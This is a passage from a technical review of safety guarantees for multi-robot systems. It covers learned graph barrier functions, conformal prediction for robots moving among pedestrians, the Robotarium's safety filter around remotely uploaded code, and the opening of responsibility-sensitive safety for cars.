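- The 2023 graph barrier, without its online corrections, succeeded less than 10% of the time in the hardest environments, compared with more than 55% for GCBF+.

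The share of GCBF+ robots that reached their goals also fell as the teams became denser, probably because of deadlocks. The controller follows a simple nominal command that cannot resolve them.

GCBF+ had a success rate above 98% with 1,024 robots and 128 obstacles, but these robots had far more room. In the plane, each had fewer than one neighbour within range on average, and in three dimensions they were spread more thinly than in training. The result shows that the controller still works in a much larger space, which is a weaker finding than success among closely packed robots.

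Zhang and colleagues also tested GCBF+ on small real drones. Six drones swapped places 32 times without a collision, though the true collision rate could still be as high as about 9% per trial. In eight further trials with large obstacles, all the drones succeeded. A laptop computed the commands and, because the drones carried no lidar, simulated the lidar readings.

### Command limits and a fallback for the network

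*Decentralized Safe and Scalable Multi-Agent Control under Limited Actuation* (Zinage, Jha and colleagues, 2024) builds the command limits into the barrier function. Its *integral* barrier function treats the command as part of the state, and the controller chooses how fast the command changes. The function h is negative if the robot is too close to something or if its command exceeds a limit, so keeping h positive prevents both.

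They do not rely on the learned controller alone. Each robot simulates its controller a few steps ahead, and if this predicts a collision, the robot switches to model predictive control with a barrier condition. To keep the computation short, they merge the margins for all neighbours into one:

h = −log(sum of e^(−50hⱼ) over all margins hⱼ)

The merged condition uses a smooth version of the smallest margin. This value can be positive only if every margin hⱼ is positive, so the condition is safe but slightly stricter than necessary. For example, ten equal margins must each be at least 0.046. Merging the conditions made the computation 1.5 to 2 times faster.

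The table gives the number of times the robots used the fallback in a maze, depending on the size of the team in training.

| Robots in training | 256 in test | 512 in test | 1,024 in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21 | 73 | 280 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The controller trained with four robots also had up to 18 deadlocks, while the other two had none. Training with a small team therefore leaves robots less able to handle crowds, since each one encounters at most three others. The limits of the GCBF+ theorem would suggest the same.

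Zinage and colleagues report that no robots collided in teams of up to 1,024 and call this a guarantee. However, they ran only five trials per experiment, and five without a collision are compatible with collisions in up to 45% of trials. They also do not prove that the fallback problem always has a solution. Their comparison includes the methods of Qin and colleagues and the 2023 graph barrier, but not GCBF+. With the methods they compared, up to 1,006 of 1,024 robots exceeded the command limits. This is unsurprising for the 2023 barrier, which was trained without actuator limits.

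*Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (2026) addresses mixed teams of robots, which GCBF+ left to future work. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies integral barriers to fast manoeuvres. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) measures its barrier in seconds and uses a neural network to estimate how soon an adversary could cause a collision. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) uses GCBF+ as the controller beneath a planner, but leaves obstacles out of its scaling tests because GCBF+ is known to deadlock around them.

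### Why a small training loss is not a certificate

The 2017 safety proof would also apply to a neural network that met the barrier conditions in every state. But training checks only sampled states, and the conditions may fail between them.

A rough calculation shows how many samples a proof would need. Suppose every sampled state meets the barrier condition with a margin of 0.02, and the margin changes by at most 1 per unit change in the state. Each sample then proves the condition for all states within 0.02 of it. In a plane, four numbers describe a neighbour's relative position and velocity. If each ranges over one unit, an evenly spaced grid needs about 6 million samples. A second neighbour raises this to about 600 trillion. The real problem is larger still, because dh/dt depends on the neighbours' commands, which depend on the neighbours' own surroundings.

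Qin and colleagues' corrections show how often the learned condition fails in practice. The controller broke the condition in almost a tenth of steps with eight drones, the same number as in training, and in a sixth of steps with 1,024 drones. Most of these failures did not lead to a collision, but the theorem no longer applies once the condition fails. Qin and colleagues name these failures as the main reason their robots are not completely safe.

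They also prove a *generalization bound*, a limit on how often a trained network fails on new data. Let ε be the probability that a new trajectory of a robot breaks a barrier condition anywhere along its length. If the networks meet all conditions with margin m on z independent training trajectories, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the N robots satisfies

ε ≤ C(log³ z)R²/m² + C log(N log(4b/m)/δ)/z

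Here R measures how flexible the networks are, b limits the size of the quantities in the conditions, and C is a constant that the theory does not specify. For suitable networks, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as the number of trajectories grows. However, Qin and colleagues use a margin m of 0.01, so dividing by m² multiplies the first term by 10,000. Without a value for C, nobody can calculate a failure rate from the formula.

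The bound also assumes that the training and test trajectories follow the same distribution. The controller helps determine which states the robots reach, so every update changes the distribution. Qin and colleagues collect new data after each update and argue that the difference becomes almost negligible, but leave a systematic analysis to later work. Even if they are right, a team of 1,024 produces different encounters from a team of eight, so the bound does not cover their scaling results.

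Even when ε is small, the chance that at least one robot breaks a condition can be large in a large team. If each robot independently has a 0.1% chance of breaking a condition during a run, at least one of 1,024 robots would do so in about 64% of runs.

Formal verification aims to prove the conditions for all states in a region. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) cites several methods for neural barriers. One verifies ReLU networks exactly, which is possible because such a network is linear within each of many small regions. Another bounds the network's derivatives. A third verifies the network during training and splits the state space into ever smaller pieces wherever a proof fails.

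Verifying a neural network is NP-complete, so computing time grows explosively in the worst case with every known method. The GCBF+ barrier has about 1,800 units in its hidden layers and applies 1,280 of them separately to each neighbour. Zhang and colleagues call it difficult, if not impossible, to verify that their method always keeps robots safe. None of the results for a thousand or more robots is backed by a proof that the robots always stay safe.

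### Hand-derived certificates fail too

Defenders of learned barriers can reply that a hand-derived certificate also loses its guarantee when its filter is infeasible, which happens often in crowds. Zhang and colleagues make this point about the 2017 barrier, which they tested on double integrators with its full-braking fallback. Nearly all the robots stayed safe, but few reached their goals because they braked so often. GCBF+ had a much higher success rate.

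Zhang and colleagues suspect that the simulation's time steps caused the remaining collisions. Another possible cause is the gap in the 2017 braking theorem, which lets a neighbour keep driving while one robot brakes.

A robot can detect an infeasible quadratic program more easily than an unsafe command from a learned controller. When the solver finds no solution, the robot knows at once that it needs a fallback manoeuvre. A GCBF+ robot runs only the controller network, which always outputs a command, without warning when it is unsafe. The earlier methods check the learned barrier during operation, but this requires the neighbours' velocities, which Zhang, Garg and Fan consider hard to measure accurately. The check also cannot reveal an error in the barrier itself, such as a positive h in a state from which the robot can no longer stop in time.

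A designer can combine learned and hand-derived barriers by feeding the learned command into a hand-derived filter as the nominal command. This keeps the hand-derived guarantee whenever the filter has a solution. But it is possible only for machines with a hand-derived barrier, and learned barriers are most useful for machines without one.

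## Robots among people

People usually avoid collisions, but nobody can assign a pedestrian a share of the avoidance effort. A person does not run a safety filter, has no known acceleration limit and may be distracted by a phone. People also react to the robot, so the robot's behaviour changes the motion it has to predict.

A designer can guard against the worst motion a person might make. Alternatively, the robot can predict each person's path and allow for the errors seen in similar past predictions. It can also plan with a model of how it and nearby people adapt to each other.

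### The whole duty plus an allowance

*Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* gives the robot the whole pairwise condition and adds an allowance for the person. Let α be the robot's acceleration limit and a the highest acceleration the designer expects from a person. If the person accelerates towards the robot at a while the robot brakes fully, the closing speed falls by only A = α − a every second. The braking-distance barrier keeps its form with this smaller A, and the robot alone must satisfy

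n·u ≥ Aw/√(2A(d − Ds)) − s²/d − γh³ + a

where n points from the person to the robot. Inside the safe set the first term is at most A, so the requirement never exceeds A + a = α. The robot can therefore always satisfy the condition for a single person.

Suppose the robot of the running example meets a person head-on, each moving at 1 metre per second, and the designer sets a to 0.5 metres per second squared. The smallest safe distance is then 4.5 metres, the same as for a robot that pursues at half its limit. With a gain of 1, the filter starts to slow the robot when the person is about 9.2 metres away. Two cooperating robots need 1.5 metres and start to slow at 2.9 metres.

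A distance of 2.5 metres is enough if the person cannot walk any faster, as it is for a pursuing robot already at top speed. But the value of a is a guess, and the guarantee holds only for people who stay within it.

The same paper tests the condition in a simulated warehouse of 12 by 12 metres, where eight robots work among four people who ignore them. In 22% of the 40-second runs, a robot came closer than the required distance to a person, another robot or a restricted zone. This rose to 70% in a warehouse four times as large, with 32 robots. Most intrusions were shallow.

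Each violation followed a moment when a robot's conditions contradicted each other, usually because people were closing in on a drone or on a robot with a hazardous load. In more than half of the cases, the robot was not moving towards the other party when the violation began. A robot that takes full responsibility for avoiding collisions does not rely on people to brake, but fulfilling that responsibility can still be impossible when several people approach at once.

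### Braking that the robot does not have

The guarantee also fails if the barrier assumes more braking than the robot's motors can deliver. In an example from the paper's proof, a robot drives at 0.8 metres per second towards a round restricted zone with a radius of 1 metre, and is 21 centimetres from its edge. The robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared, but the barrier assumes 2. The barrier therefore allows 16 centimetres for stopping, which makes h positive, but the robot needs 32. Even if it swerves, the robot will be at least 5 centimetres inside the zone after 0.8 seconds. The paper also proves that when a person accelerates towards the robot, some states that the barrier classifies as safe lead to a violation under every permitted command.

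The paper simulates a heavy drone meeting a person who walks straight at it, from 91 different starting states. The drone's safety filter is set to the braking of a lighter model, which is about twice the drone's actual braking. With a gain of 1, the drone could not meet the filter's condition in 1% of the encounters, but it always kept the required distance of 1 metre. With a gain of 30, it failed to meet the condition in every encounter and came too close in 48% of them, with distances down to 0.75 metres. With the correct braking figure, it kept the required distance at every gain.

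A robot with a low gain brakes so early that it seldom needs its full braking power. An engineer who tests only at a low gain may therefore not discover that the braking figure is wrong until someone raises the gain to make the robots faster.

### Regions sized by past errors

The space a robot must allow for worst-case movement grows quickly as it plans further ahead, just as it does when messages arrive late. A person who may accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared in any direction could be 4 metres off their steady course after four seconds. Most people keep walking steadily, so a planner that avoids the whole circle of 4-metre radius wastes a lot of space.

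*Conformal prediction* replaces the assumed limit with measured errors. Suppose a program predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second, and the designer compares its predictions with the actual positions of 19 recorded pedestrians. The 18th smallest error is 42 centimetres. If the next pedestrian behaves like the recorded ones, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It has a 90% chance of taking one of the first 18 places, so a circle with a radius of 42 centimetres around the prediction has the same chance of containing the pedestrian.

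In general, for K recorded errors and a permitted failure probability δ, the radius is the p-th smallest error, where

p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

The rule works for any prediction program, and a poor one only makes the circles larger. But a high level of certainty requires many recordings. For 99% certainty with 19 recordings, p is 20, but there are only 19 errors, so the radius is infinite.

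The 90% is also an average over all the sets of recordings the designer might have collected. An unlucky set of 19 gives a circle that is too small, and the same circle is used in every later encounter. There is about an 8% chance that a circle based on 19 recordings covers less than 80% of pedestrians. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) therefore uses a stricter guarantee, which holds with a chosen confidence for the one set of recordings the designer has.

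In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) built these circles into a planner that keeps the robot at least the safety distance plus the radius away from each predicted position. To cover a whole journey, they divided the permitted failure probability among its steps. With 20 steps and a total of 5%, each step may fail with a probability of 0.25%, which requires at least 399 recordings. They used 2,000, so each radius was the 1,996th smallest error.

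They tested the circles on three pedestrians from a crowd simulator. The pedestrians stayed inside their circles at every step in 498 of 500 test cases (99.6%), above the guaranteed 95%. In a driving simulator, a car then crossed an intersection with four pedestrians and came too close to one in a single run out of 100.

The intersection result is more a measurement than a confirmation of the theorem. Lindemann and colleagues had too few recordings to size the circles for all 60 steps, so they sized them for 30. They also used the smallest radius they had found for each prediction length and added slack to the safety condition. In both tests, the simulated pedestrians followed paths generated beforehand, so they could not react to the robot.

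A barrier filter can use the same circles. In Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, the barrier function for a drone among five others is

h = distance to the predicted position − collision distance − r

where r is the calibrated radius. This h contains only positions, so the calibrated radius does not replace the stopping distance that the braking barrier includes.

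### Do people still move as they did in the recordings?

Calibration relies on the next pedestrian behaving like those in the recordings. Lindemann and colleagues explicitly assume that the robot's actions do not change how people move. They consider this approximately true for a car that drives conservatively but acknowledge that it may fail when a robot gets too close to someone.

The assumption can fail even if the crowd stays the same. Suppose a designer records pedestrians around a slow robot and finds small errors. The small circles then let the robot pass closer and faster, so people step aside more sharply and the errors grow. The recordings no longer represent how people react to the robot. Binny and Dixit call this an *endogenous distribution shift*, a change in people's behaviour caused by the robot's controller.

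Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian. The pedestrian walks at half a metre per second and also moves away from the car, faster when the car is closer. The prediction program deliberately leaves out this reaction. A radius of about 0.54 metres, calibrated once without the car's influence, should have contained the pedestrian's path 90% of the time but almost never did.

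This does not mean that the car nearly always hit the pedestrian, because someone who backs away from a car leaves the predicted region in a safe direction. But a pedestrian who hurries across in front of an approaching car also leaves the region, and the calibration does not help predict either movement.

### Recalibrating after the robot changes

The obvious remedy is to collect new data whenever the controller changes. But the new data produce a new radius, which changes the controller again. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues break this circle by limiting how much the radius may shrink at once. Let r be the current radius and q the radius that the latest data support. A constant κ bounds how much people's motion can change for each metre of change in the radius. If q is smaller than r, the next radius is

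(q + κr)/(1 + κ)

For example, if r = 2 metres, q = 0.8 metres and κ = 0.5, the next radius is 1.2 metres. This shrinks the radius by 0.8 metres, so people's errors may grow by up to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 metres, and adding this to q gives 1.2 metres. If the new data require a larger radius, a similar formula increases it by more than the data alone require.

In the car simulation, the radius settled near 0.78 metres and maintained the guaranteed coverage. When the researchers recalibrated after every change but left out the allowance, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only after the radius stabilized.

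The method would be hard to use with real people. Each round in the car simulation used 1,000 encounters with the same plan, and someone has to know κ before the robot meets anyone. The theory also assumes that a small change in the plan causes only a small change in people's paths, but a slight difference in a car's speed may change whether a pedestrian crosses before or after it.

Binny and Dixit also alternate between calibrating and driving. They prove that the process settles if each change in the radius leads, through people's reactions, to a smaller change in the next one. The proof also requires the planner to respond smoothly, but its response jumps when it switches from passing someone on the left to passing on the right. In simulations with two and three agents, their method raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction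 for Crowd Navigation* (2025) simulates how people would react to each candidate plan and calibrates on the results. This avoids collecting new encounters, but it makes the reliability of the circles depend on how accurately the simulation reproduces people's reactions.

Other methods adjust the radius while the robot is driving. Suppose the target miss rate is 10%. The program enlarges the radius by 9 centimetres after each miss and shrinks it by 1 centimetre after each correct prediction. The radius stops drifting when there are nine correct predictions for every miss, which is the target rate. The program needs no assumption about why people's behaviour has changed.

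But the method adjusts only after a prediction has failed. It controls how often predictions fail over a long period and gives no guarantee for the encounter in which someone first does something unexpected. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this kind on the fraction of time steps in which a robot is too close to someone. The bound consists of the target rate, the fraction of steps on which the robot fails to track a nearby person or finds no manoeuvre that passes its safety check, and a correction that shrinks very slowly over time. With the theorem's main constant set to 1, the correction is still 13 percentage points after 180,000 steps, or one hour at 50 steps per second.

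### Results in simulated crowds

CoCoNav's planner treats the calibrated circles as a preference, so it always returns a path. A second program then checks that path against the circles. If the path fails, the robot looks for a fallback manoeuvre that passes, such as slowing down or turning while braking. If none passes, the robot brakes anyway and records that no safe action was available.

Guo and colleagues simulated 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians in a 10 by 10 metre area. The crowd walked towards the robot, across its path or in all directions. They ran each combination of crowd size and walking pattern ten times. The table adds up the results for the three patterns and compares CoCoNav with MPPI, a planner that averages many randomly sampled paths.

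| Of 30 runs each | 4 people | 8 people | 12 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNav: arrivals / runs with a collision | 30 / 0 | 27 / 1 | 26 / 1 |
| MPPI: arrivals / runs with a collision | 26 / 2 | 11 / 4 | 10 / 20 |

A run can count as both an arrival and a collision. One collision in 30 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of about 15%. For eight people walking in all directions, Guo and colleagues report one collision in ten runs in their main comparison and two in ten in a later one, so the small differences could be chance. The difference from MPPI with 12 people is much too large to be chance.

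The safety check contributed less. The robot's smallest distance to a pedestrian averaged 56 centimetres with the check and 52 without it, a difference no larger than the typical variation between runs. Most of the benefit over stricter planners came from treating the circles as a preference. A planner that enforced adaptive circles as hard limits rarely hit anyone, but the circles sometimes grew without bound and left the robot no path. When a crowd of eight walked towards the robot, it never arrived in time.

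*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) reduces the wasted space by replacing circular regions with elliptical ones. Prediction errors are often much larger in one direction than in another, and a circle has to be wide enough for the largest. An ellipse that extends 50 centimetres from its centre in one direction and 20 in the other covers 60% less area than a circle with a radius of 50 centimetres. Li and colleagues report a reduction of that size, with more of the true positions inside the regions than before.

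A robot was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated area of 12 by 12 metres with 20 people, then tested among crowds that moved differently, by crossing, merging or walking at different speeds. Its success rate was 5.7 to 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier methods, and its collision rate was 5.4 to 6.6 points lower. Each method was tested 250 times for each of five training runs, so these differences are more reliable than those from ten runs.

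However, the ellipses only help to set a penalty during training, so the trained robot may still drive into one. The program also limits the ellipses' size, even when the errors require larger ones. The resulting robot copes better with unfamiliar crowds but has no safety guarantee in any of them.

All the people in these comparisons were simulated, though CoCoNav's prediction program learned from recordings of real pedestrians. Both teams also ran their methods on a physical robot, and Guo and colleagues used a four-legged one with a camera and a laser scanner. Neither team reports collision or arrival rates from these physical trials, so the trials show that the software runs on a robot but not how safe it is among real people.

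### People who make room

A robot that allows for every possible movement of a crowd may find no path and stop, which researchers call the *freezing robot problem*. Lindemann and colleagues attribute it to large prediction uncertainty. In *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause argued that better predictions of each individual would not solve the problem, because people get through dense crowds by making room for each other.

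For example, suppose a robot with a radius of 35 centimetres approaches two people with radii of 25 centimetres, whose centres are 1.6 metres apart. The robot needs at least 1.2 metres between their centres to fit. If the planner adds a calibrated radius of 30 centimetres around each person, it requires 1.8 metres and rejects the gap. If each person would step 15 centimetres aside for an approaching robot, the gap would widen to 1.9 metres, but they won't move if the robot waits for the gap to widen before it approaches.

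In *SICNav*, Samavi, Han and colleagues (2023) let the planner account for how pedestrians react to the robot. They model each pedestrian as following optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, the rule by which two robots each make half of the necessary correction. The planner works out how pedestrians would respond to any path the robot might take, and solves for the robot's path and their responses together. To make this fast enough, they replace each pedestrian's optimization with the equations its solution must satisfy, which leaves a single problem to solve. They tested the method in two simulators and on a real robot indoors.

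In *Deploying SICNav in the Field*, Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues (2025) took the robot into indoor and outdoor places that were new to it. It drove nearly 7 kilometres by itself in two hours, at about 1 metre per second. This is stronger evidence of practical use than another simulation, but the distance is short for measuring rare events. Even 7 kilometres without a collision would be compatible with a true rate of one collision every 2.3 kilometres.

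This model again predicts that the person will help avoid a collision. Someone who does not notice the robot will not make their half of the correction, which leaves the robot in the same position as one that makes its own half while a neighbouring robot makes none. Frequent replanning helps only if the robot still has room to stop when it detects that the prediction was wrong.

A designer could guard against this by passing the planner's commands through a whole-duty filter. But that filter assumes people may accelerate towards the robot, so it would also stop the robot from approaching people who would have stepped aside. The robot would freeze again in a dense crowd.

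## The Robotarium: barrier certificates around strangers' code

The Robotarium, a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, lets people anywhere program its small wheeled robots over the internet. Its operators do not know what an uploaded program is meant to do, whether it contains errors, or whether its author wants to break something. But the laboratory owns all the robots, so it can and does put a safety filter around every one, which would be impossible with pedestrians.

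Magnus Egerstedt, one of the three designers of the 2017 certificate, started the project because few research groups can afford a multi-robot laboratory, and those that have one hardly use it. In *Robotarium*, a recorded talk, Egerstedt (2020) estimates that the robots in his busy laboratory were moving less than 5% of the time.

The full-size laboratory opened in August 2017, after a tabletop prototype of 130 by 90 centimetres. Georgia Tech's *Robotarium* describes an arena of 12 by 14 feet (about 3.7 by 4.3 metres) with overhead motion-capture cameras and up to 80 palm-sized robots, which recharge themselves between experiments. The chargers are wireless because robots jostling for a place at an ordinary charger could cause a short circuit and sparks, according to THE Journal's *New Facility Enables Remote Users to Control Robot Swarms* (2017).

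### From upload to returned data

A user first tests a program in a simulator at home. The program contains a loop that reads the robots' positions and headings and returns a velocity for each robot. The user uploads it with a short description of the experiment, and the server checks it for errors and queues it.

When the program's turn comes, it runs on the laboratory's server. Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues (2016), in *The Robotarium*, do not let users steer the robots live, for security reasons. At each step, overhead cameras supply the positions, the user's program computes velocities, the safety filter corrects them, and the server sends the result to the robots by Wi-Fi. A controller on each robot then turns the wheels. The user's program can therefore command the motors only through the filter. Afterwards the robots drive back to their chargers, and the user receives the recorded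 data and a video.

In the 2016 design, the server also simulates each program 50 times before running it, with random errors in the robots' starting positions, their motion and the camera readings. It adds up the kinetic energy that the robots lose in collisions, D, and calculates a safety score

S = 1 − D/Dmax

where Dmax is the most damage the operators will tolerate. A program without collisions scores 1. If the team's score and every robot's individual score are positive, the program may run without the filter. Pickem, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium*, give users whose programs score too low a choice between improving the code and accepting the filter.

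### Why standing still always works

Egerstedt gives three reasons why existing avoidance methods did not suit the laboratory. The robots drive so close together that the usual repulsive force between neighbours would become too strong. They can cooperate, whereas most methods assume that a neighbour may move in any way. The operators also do not know the robots' goals, so the method cannot use that information.

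Pickem and colleagues set three requirements for the filter. The robots must provably avoid collisions, the filter may change a user's command only when a collision is imminent, and it must keep up with more than 30 updates per second.

The users' commands are velocities, so a barrier built from position alone is enough. For two robots at positions xi and xj with velocities ui and uj, and a safety distance Ds, the filter uses

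h = |xi − xj|² − Ds²

and requires

2(xi − xj)·(ui − uj) ≥ −γh

The filter applies this condition to every pair and adds similar conditions for the arena walls, as well as the speed limits.

If d is the distance between the robots, the condition limits their closing speed to γ(d² − Ds²)/2d. The prototype's robots have a top speed of 10 centimetres per second, so two of them can approach each other at 20 centimetres per second. With a safety distance of 8 centimetres and γ = 1 per second, the filter would start to slow them when they are 42 centimetres apart, almost half the width of the table. With γ = 10, it would start when they are about 10 centimetres apart. The designer therefore decides, by setting γ, how close a collision must be to count as "imminent".

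When every robot stands still, the left side of the condition is zero. Inside the safe set, h is zero or positive, so the right side is zero or negative and the condition holds. Standing still also satisfies the conditions for all pairs, the walls and the speed limits at once, so the filter always has a solution inside the safe set, unlike a filter for robots commanded by acceleration. But if an error pushes two robots closer than their safety distance, they have to move apart, and standing still is no longer a solution.

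The server solves one quadratic program for the whole team. On the prototype's computer, this took 5.6 milliseconds for 10 robots and 78 milliseconds for 100. A team of 100 would therefore get about 13 updates per second, less than half the required 30.

### From a moving point to two wheels

The formula treats a robot as a point that can immediately move in any direction. For robots with two driven wheels, the solution is again to control a point ahead of the axle, as in Kim and colleagues' method for mixed teams. *Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation* (Emam, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2021) places this point 3 centimetres ahead of the axle, at the centre of the robot's body. The robot has to turn at about half a revolution per second to move the point sideways at 10 centimetres per second.

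Real robots do not follow such commands exactly. Pickem and colleagues fitted their model to 30,000 measurements and found that the prototype's robots drove at only 81 to 86% of the modelled speed and turned at 46% of the modelled rate. After they built these factors into the simulator, the simulated and real paths of a robot driving between waypoints differed by 5 millimetres on average.

That figure makes the model look more accurate than it is, because it compares each real position with the nearest point anywhere on the simulated path. A robot that follows the right path but runs late counts as accurate, even though it could collide with another robot crossing the path.

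### Swapping places for half an hour

In the first hardware demonstrations, four robots and later ten swapped places on the prototype with the filter on. Egerstedt's talk shows 35 robots on the full-size arena, all heading through the same central point. They get past each other in a spiral that nobody programmed. Like the 2017 tests, these demonstrations don't show how often the filter fails.

Pickem and colleagues point out that in a laboratory that runs continuously, even a small chance of collision makes a collision almost certain over time.

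Emam and colleagues had seven robots on a circle swap places repeatedly for 30 minutes. With the ordinary filter, the first violation came after five repetitions, so a demonstration of one or two swaps would have shown none. More violations followed, mostly when the robots crowded together near the centre. The researchers attribute them to network delays, slipping wheels and errors in the robot model.

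Wheel slip can make the filter's calculations wrong. Suppose one robot follows another, each with a command to drive at 10 centimetres per second. The filter calculates that the gap between them stays constant. If the leader's wheels slip and it moves at only 8 centimetres per second, the gap shrinks by 2 centimetres every second.

*Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* (2019) had already proposed barriers for the laboratory that allow for such errors. In the 2021 version, the filter requires the barrier condition to hold for every error within a range that Emam and colleagues estimate from the robots' recorded motion. They use Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that predicts a quantity together with its uncertainty. The range is the predicted error plus or minus two standard deviations, which should cover about 95% of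 cases.

The condition is linear in the errors, so the filter has to check only their extreme combinations. Each robot has two command components, a forward speed and a turning rate, so a pair has four uncertain quantities and 2⁴ = 16 combinations. For seven robots, the 21 pairwise conditions become 336. The computer still solved the program 220 times per second on average. In the model, errors are proportional to the command, so a robot commanded to stand still has no error, and the zero command remains a solution.

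With the robust filter, the seven robots had no violations in 30 minutes, but they completed only 42 swaps, against 82 with the ordinary filter. Three of the 42 took unusually long, probably because of network delays, so the robust filter's caution explains only part of the difference. Its average squared change to the commands was also 57% larger.

In another experiment, the robots learned the error range while driving in an arena that weakened all their commands by 20% in one quarter of its area, and again there were no violations. However, each result comes from a single run, and even if the 42 swaps were independent, the absence of violations would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7% per swap. Emam and colleagues describe the guarantee as only probabilistic, since it depends on a range estimated from data.

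### Users, failures and funding

*CPS TTP Option Synergy Safe and Secure Open Access Multi Robot Systems*, a project summary, reports more than 110 registered users soon after the opening. By September 2020 there were about 1,200, but 40% of them had never run an experiment. Some only wanted the simulator, and others were on teams where one person submitted all the code. Outside groups had published over 100 peer-reviewed papers using the laboratory. Georgia Tech kept it open when the campus closed in March 2020, and usage grew as researchers lost access to their own robots.

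The laboratory's operators, Wilson and colleagues, reviewed its early years in *The Robotarium* (2020). A 2021 paper on automating the laboratory, also titled *The Robotarium*, reports that 0.76% of 3,402 experiments in one year failed and needed a person to restore operation. That is about 26 failures, or one every two weeks. The figure covers failures of every kind, not only collisions, and would exclude light collisions after which the robots kept driving.

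Wilson and Egerstedt (2023), in *The Robotarium*, still describe the laboratory as open to everyone, free of charge, for academic and educational use. That account is more than three years old, so the laboratory may no longer be running. Its funding was already precarious in 2020. Research agencies had paid for construction but not maintenance, and Egerstedt kept the laboratory going by including it in his own grant proposals, which he did not consider a long-term solution.

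### What the operator controls, and what the filter misses

The certificate's assumptions are easier to meet in the Robotarium than in most places because one operator owns the robots, the cameras and the filter. A user cannot exempt a robot from its share of collision avoidance or report a false position for it. AI agents run by separate operators have no single party that can enforce such assumptions.

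In an early experiment from the University of Illinois, five robots tried to meet at one point while a sixth, malicious robot tried to prevent it. The algorithm contained no collision avoidance and relied on the laboratory's filter. The filter also applied to the sixth robot's commands, so that robot could try to disrupt the meeting but could not ram the others.

The operators can switch the filter off, though uploaded code cannot. Pickem and colleagues claim provable protection even against malicious users, yet their design lets a program with a high safety score run unfiltered. A malicious program could behave well in the simulator and badly on the real robots. Simulation can also miss accidental faults, since a fault that appears in one run out of a hundred has about a 60% chance of never appearing in 50 simulations. In 2020 the filter still stayed on unless a user convinced the operators,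 through simulation or by email, that the code was safe.

Even when it is on, the filter protects only against collisions. A program that leaves the robots standing still satisfies every condition, even though it keeps other users waiting in the queue. The filter can also cause a standstill when robots block each other. To make this less likely, Emam and colleagues weight the objective to penalize changes to a robot's forward speed more than changes to its turning rate.

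The filter can also distort an experiment. If a user's algorithm is supposed to bring all the robots to one point, the filter stops them at the safety distance. The returned data then reflect both the algorithm and the filter, so the user needs to know when the filter intervened.

Tracking is another weak point, because the filter works with the wrong positions if the cameras lose a robot or confuse it with another. Robots can also fail by themselves. In three long trials totaling 408 automatic charging cycles, staff had to step in three times because a robot's software had frozen.

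An attack on the server would be more serious. Users' programs run on the same server that commands the robots, so an attacker who broke out of a program's permitted area could send commands that bypass the filter. Egerstedt reports several cyberattacks on the laboratory but doesn't say whether any reached the robots. The improvements listed in the 2021 paper include modern virtualization, which can confine each program to an isolated part of a computer.

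*Safe and Secure Open-Access Multi-Robot Systems*, a project poster by Egerstedt, Ames and colleagues, proposes further defences. Decoy robots called "HoneyBots" would attract attackers so that the operators could develop defences against them. Formal verification would check the system at several layers, with different levels of trust for different users. The poster also suggests outsourcing certificates to the users, who would presumably have to supply a proof that their code is safe. The operators would then only have to check the proof, which is usually easier than finding one.

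## Responsibility-sensitive safety for road vehicles

The Robotarium puts the same filter around all its robots, but nobody can do this for every vehicle on a public road because the vehicles have different owners. Drivers instead rely on shared rules about who has to brake for whom. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) expressed some of these rules mathematically in a model they called *responsibility-sensitive safety*, or RSS. All three worked at Mobileye, an Intel-owned developer of driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

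Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) aims to guarantee that a car never causes a crash. This is weaker than guaranteeing that the car is never in a crash, which is impossible because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop the others from hitting it. RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof of safety because test driving cannot supply enough evidence. They put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at one per million hours and argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer, which means one per billion hours. A billion hours of driving is about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would require repeating the test. Even then the evidence would be weak, since a car that causes one fatal accident per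 billion hours has a 37% chance of driving that long without causing any.

### The safe following distance

Suppose one car follows another. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, and the driver or computer of the rear car needs a moment to react. In the worst case, the rear car is still accelerating during that moment. The smallest safe gap is the rear car's total stopping distance minus the front car's:

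d = vr ρ + ½aρ² + (vr + aρ)²/2b − vf²/2B

If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. The symbols are:

- vr and vf, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time
- b, the braking that the rear car is sure to achieve afterwards
- B, the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car

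The table shows this calculation for two cars driving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of half a second and a = 2 metres per second squared. The last row assumes a lane full of cars, each 4.5 metres long.

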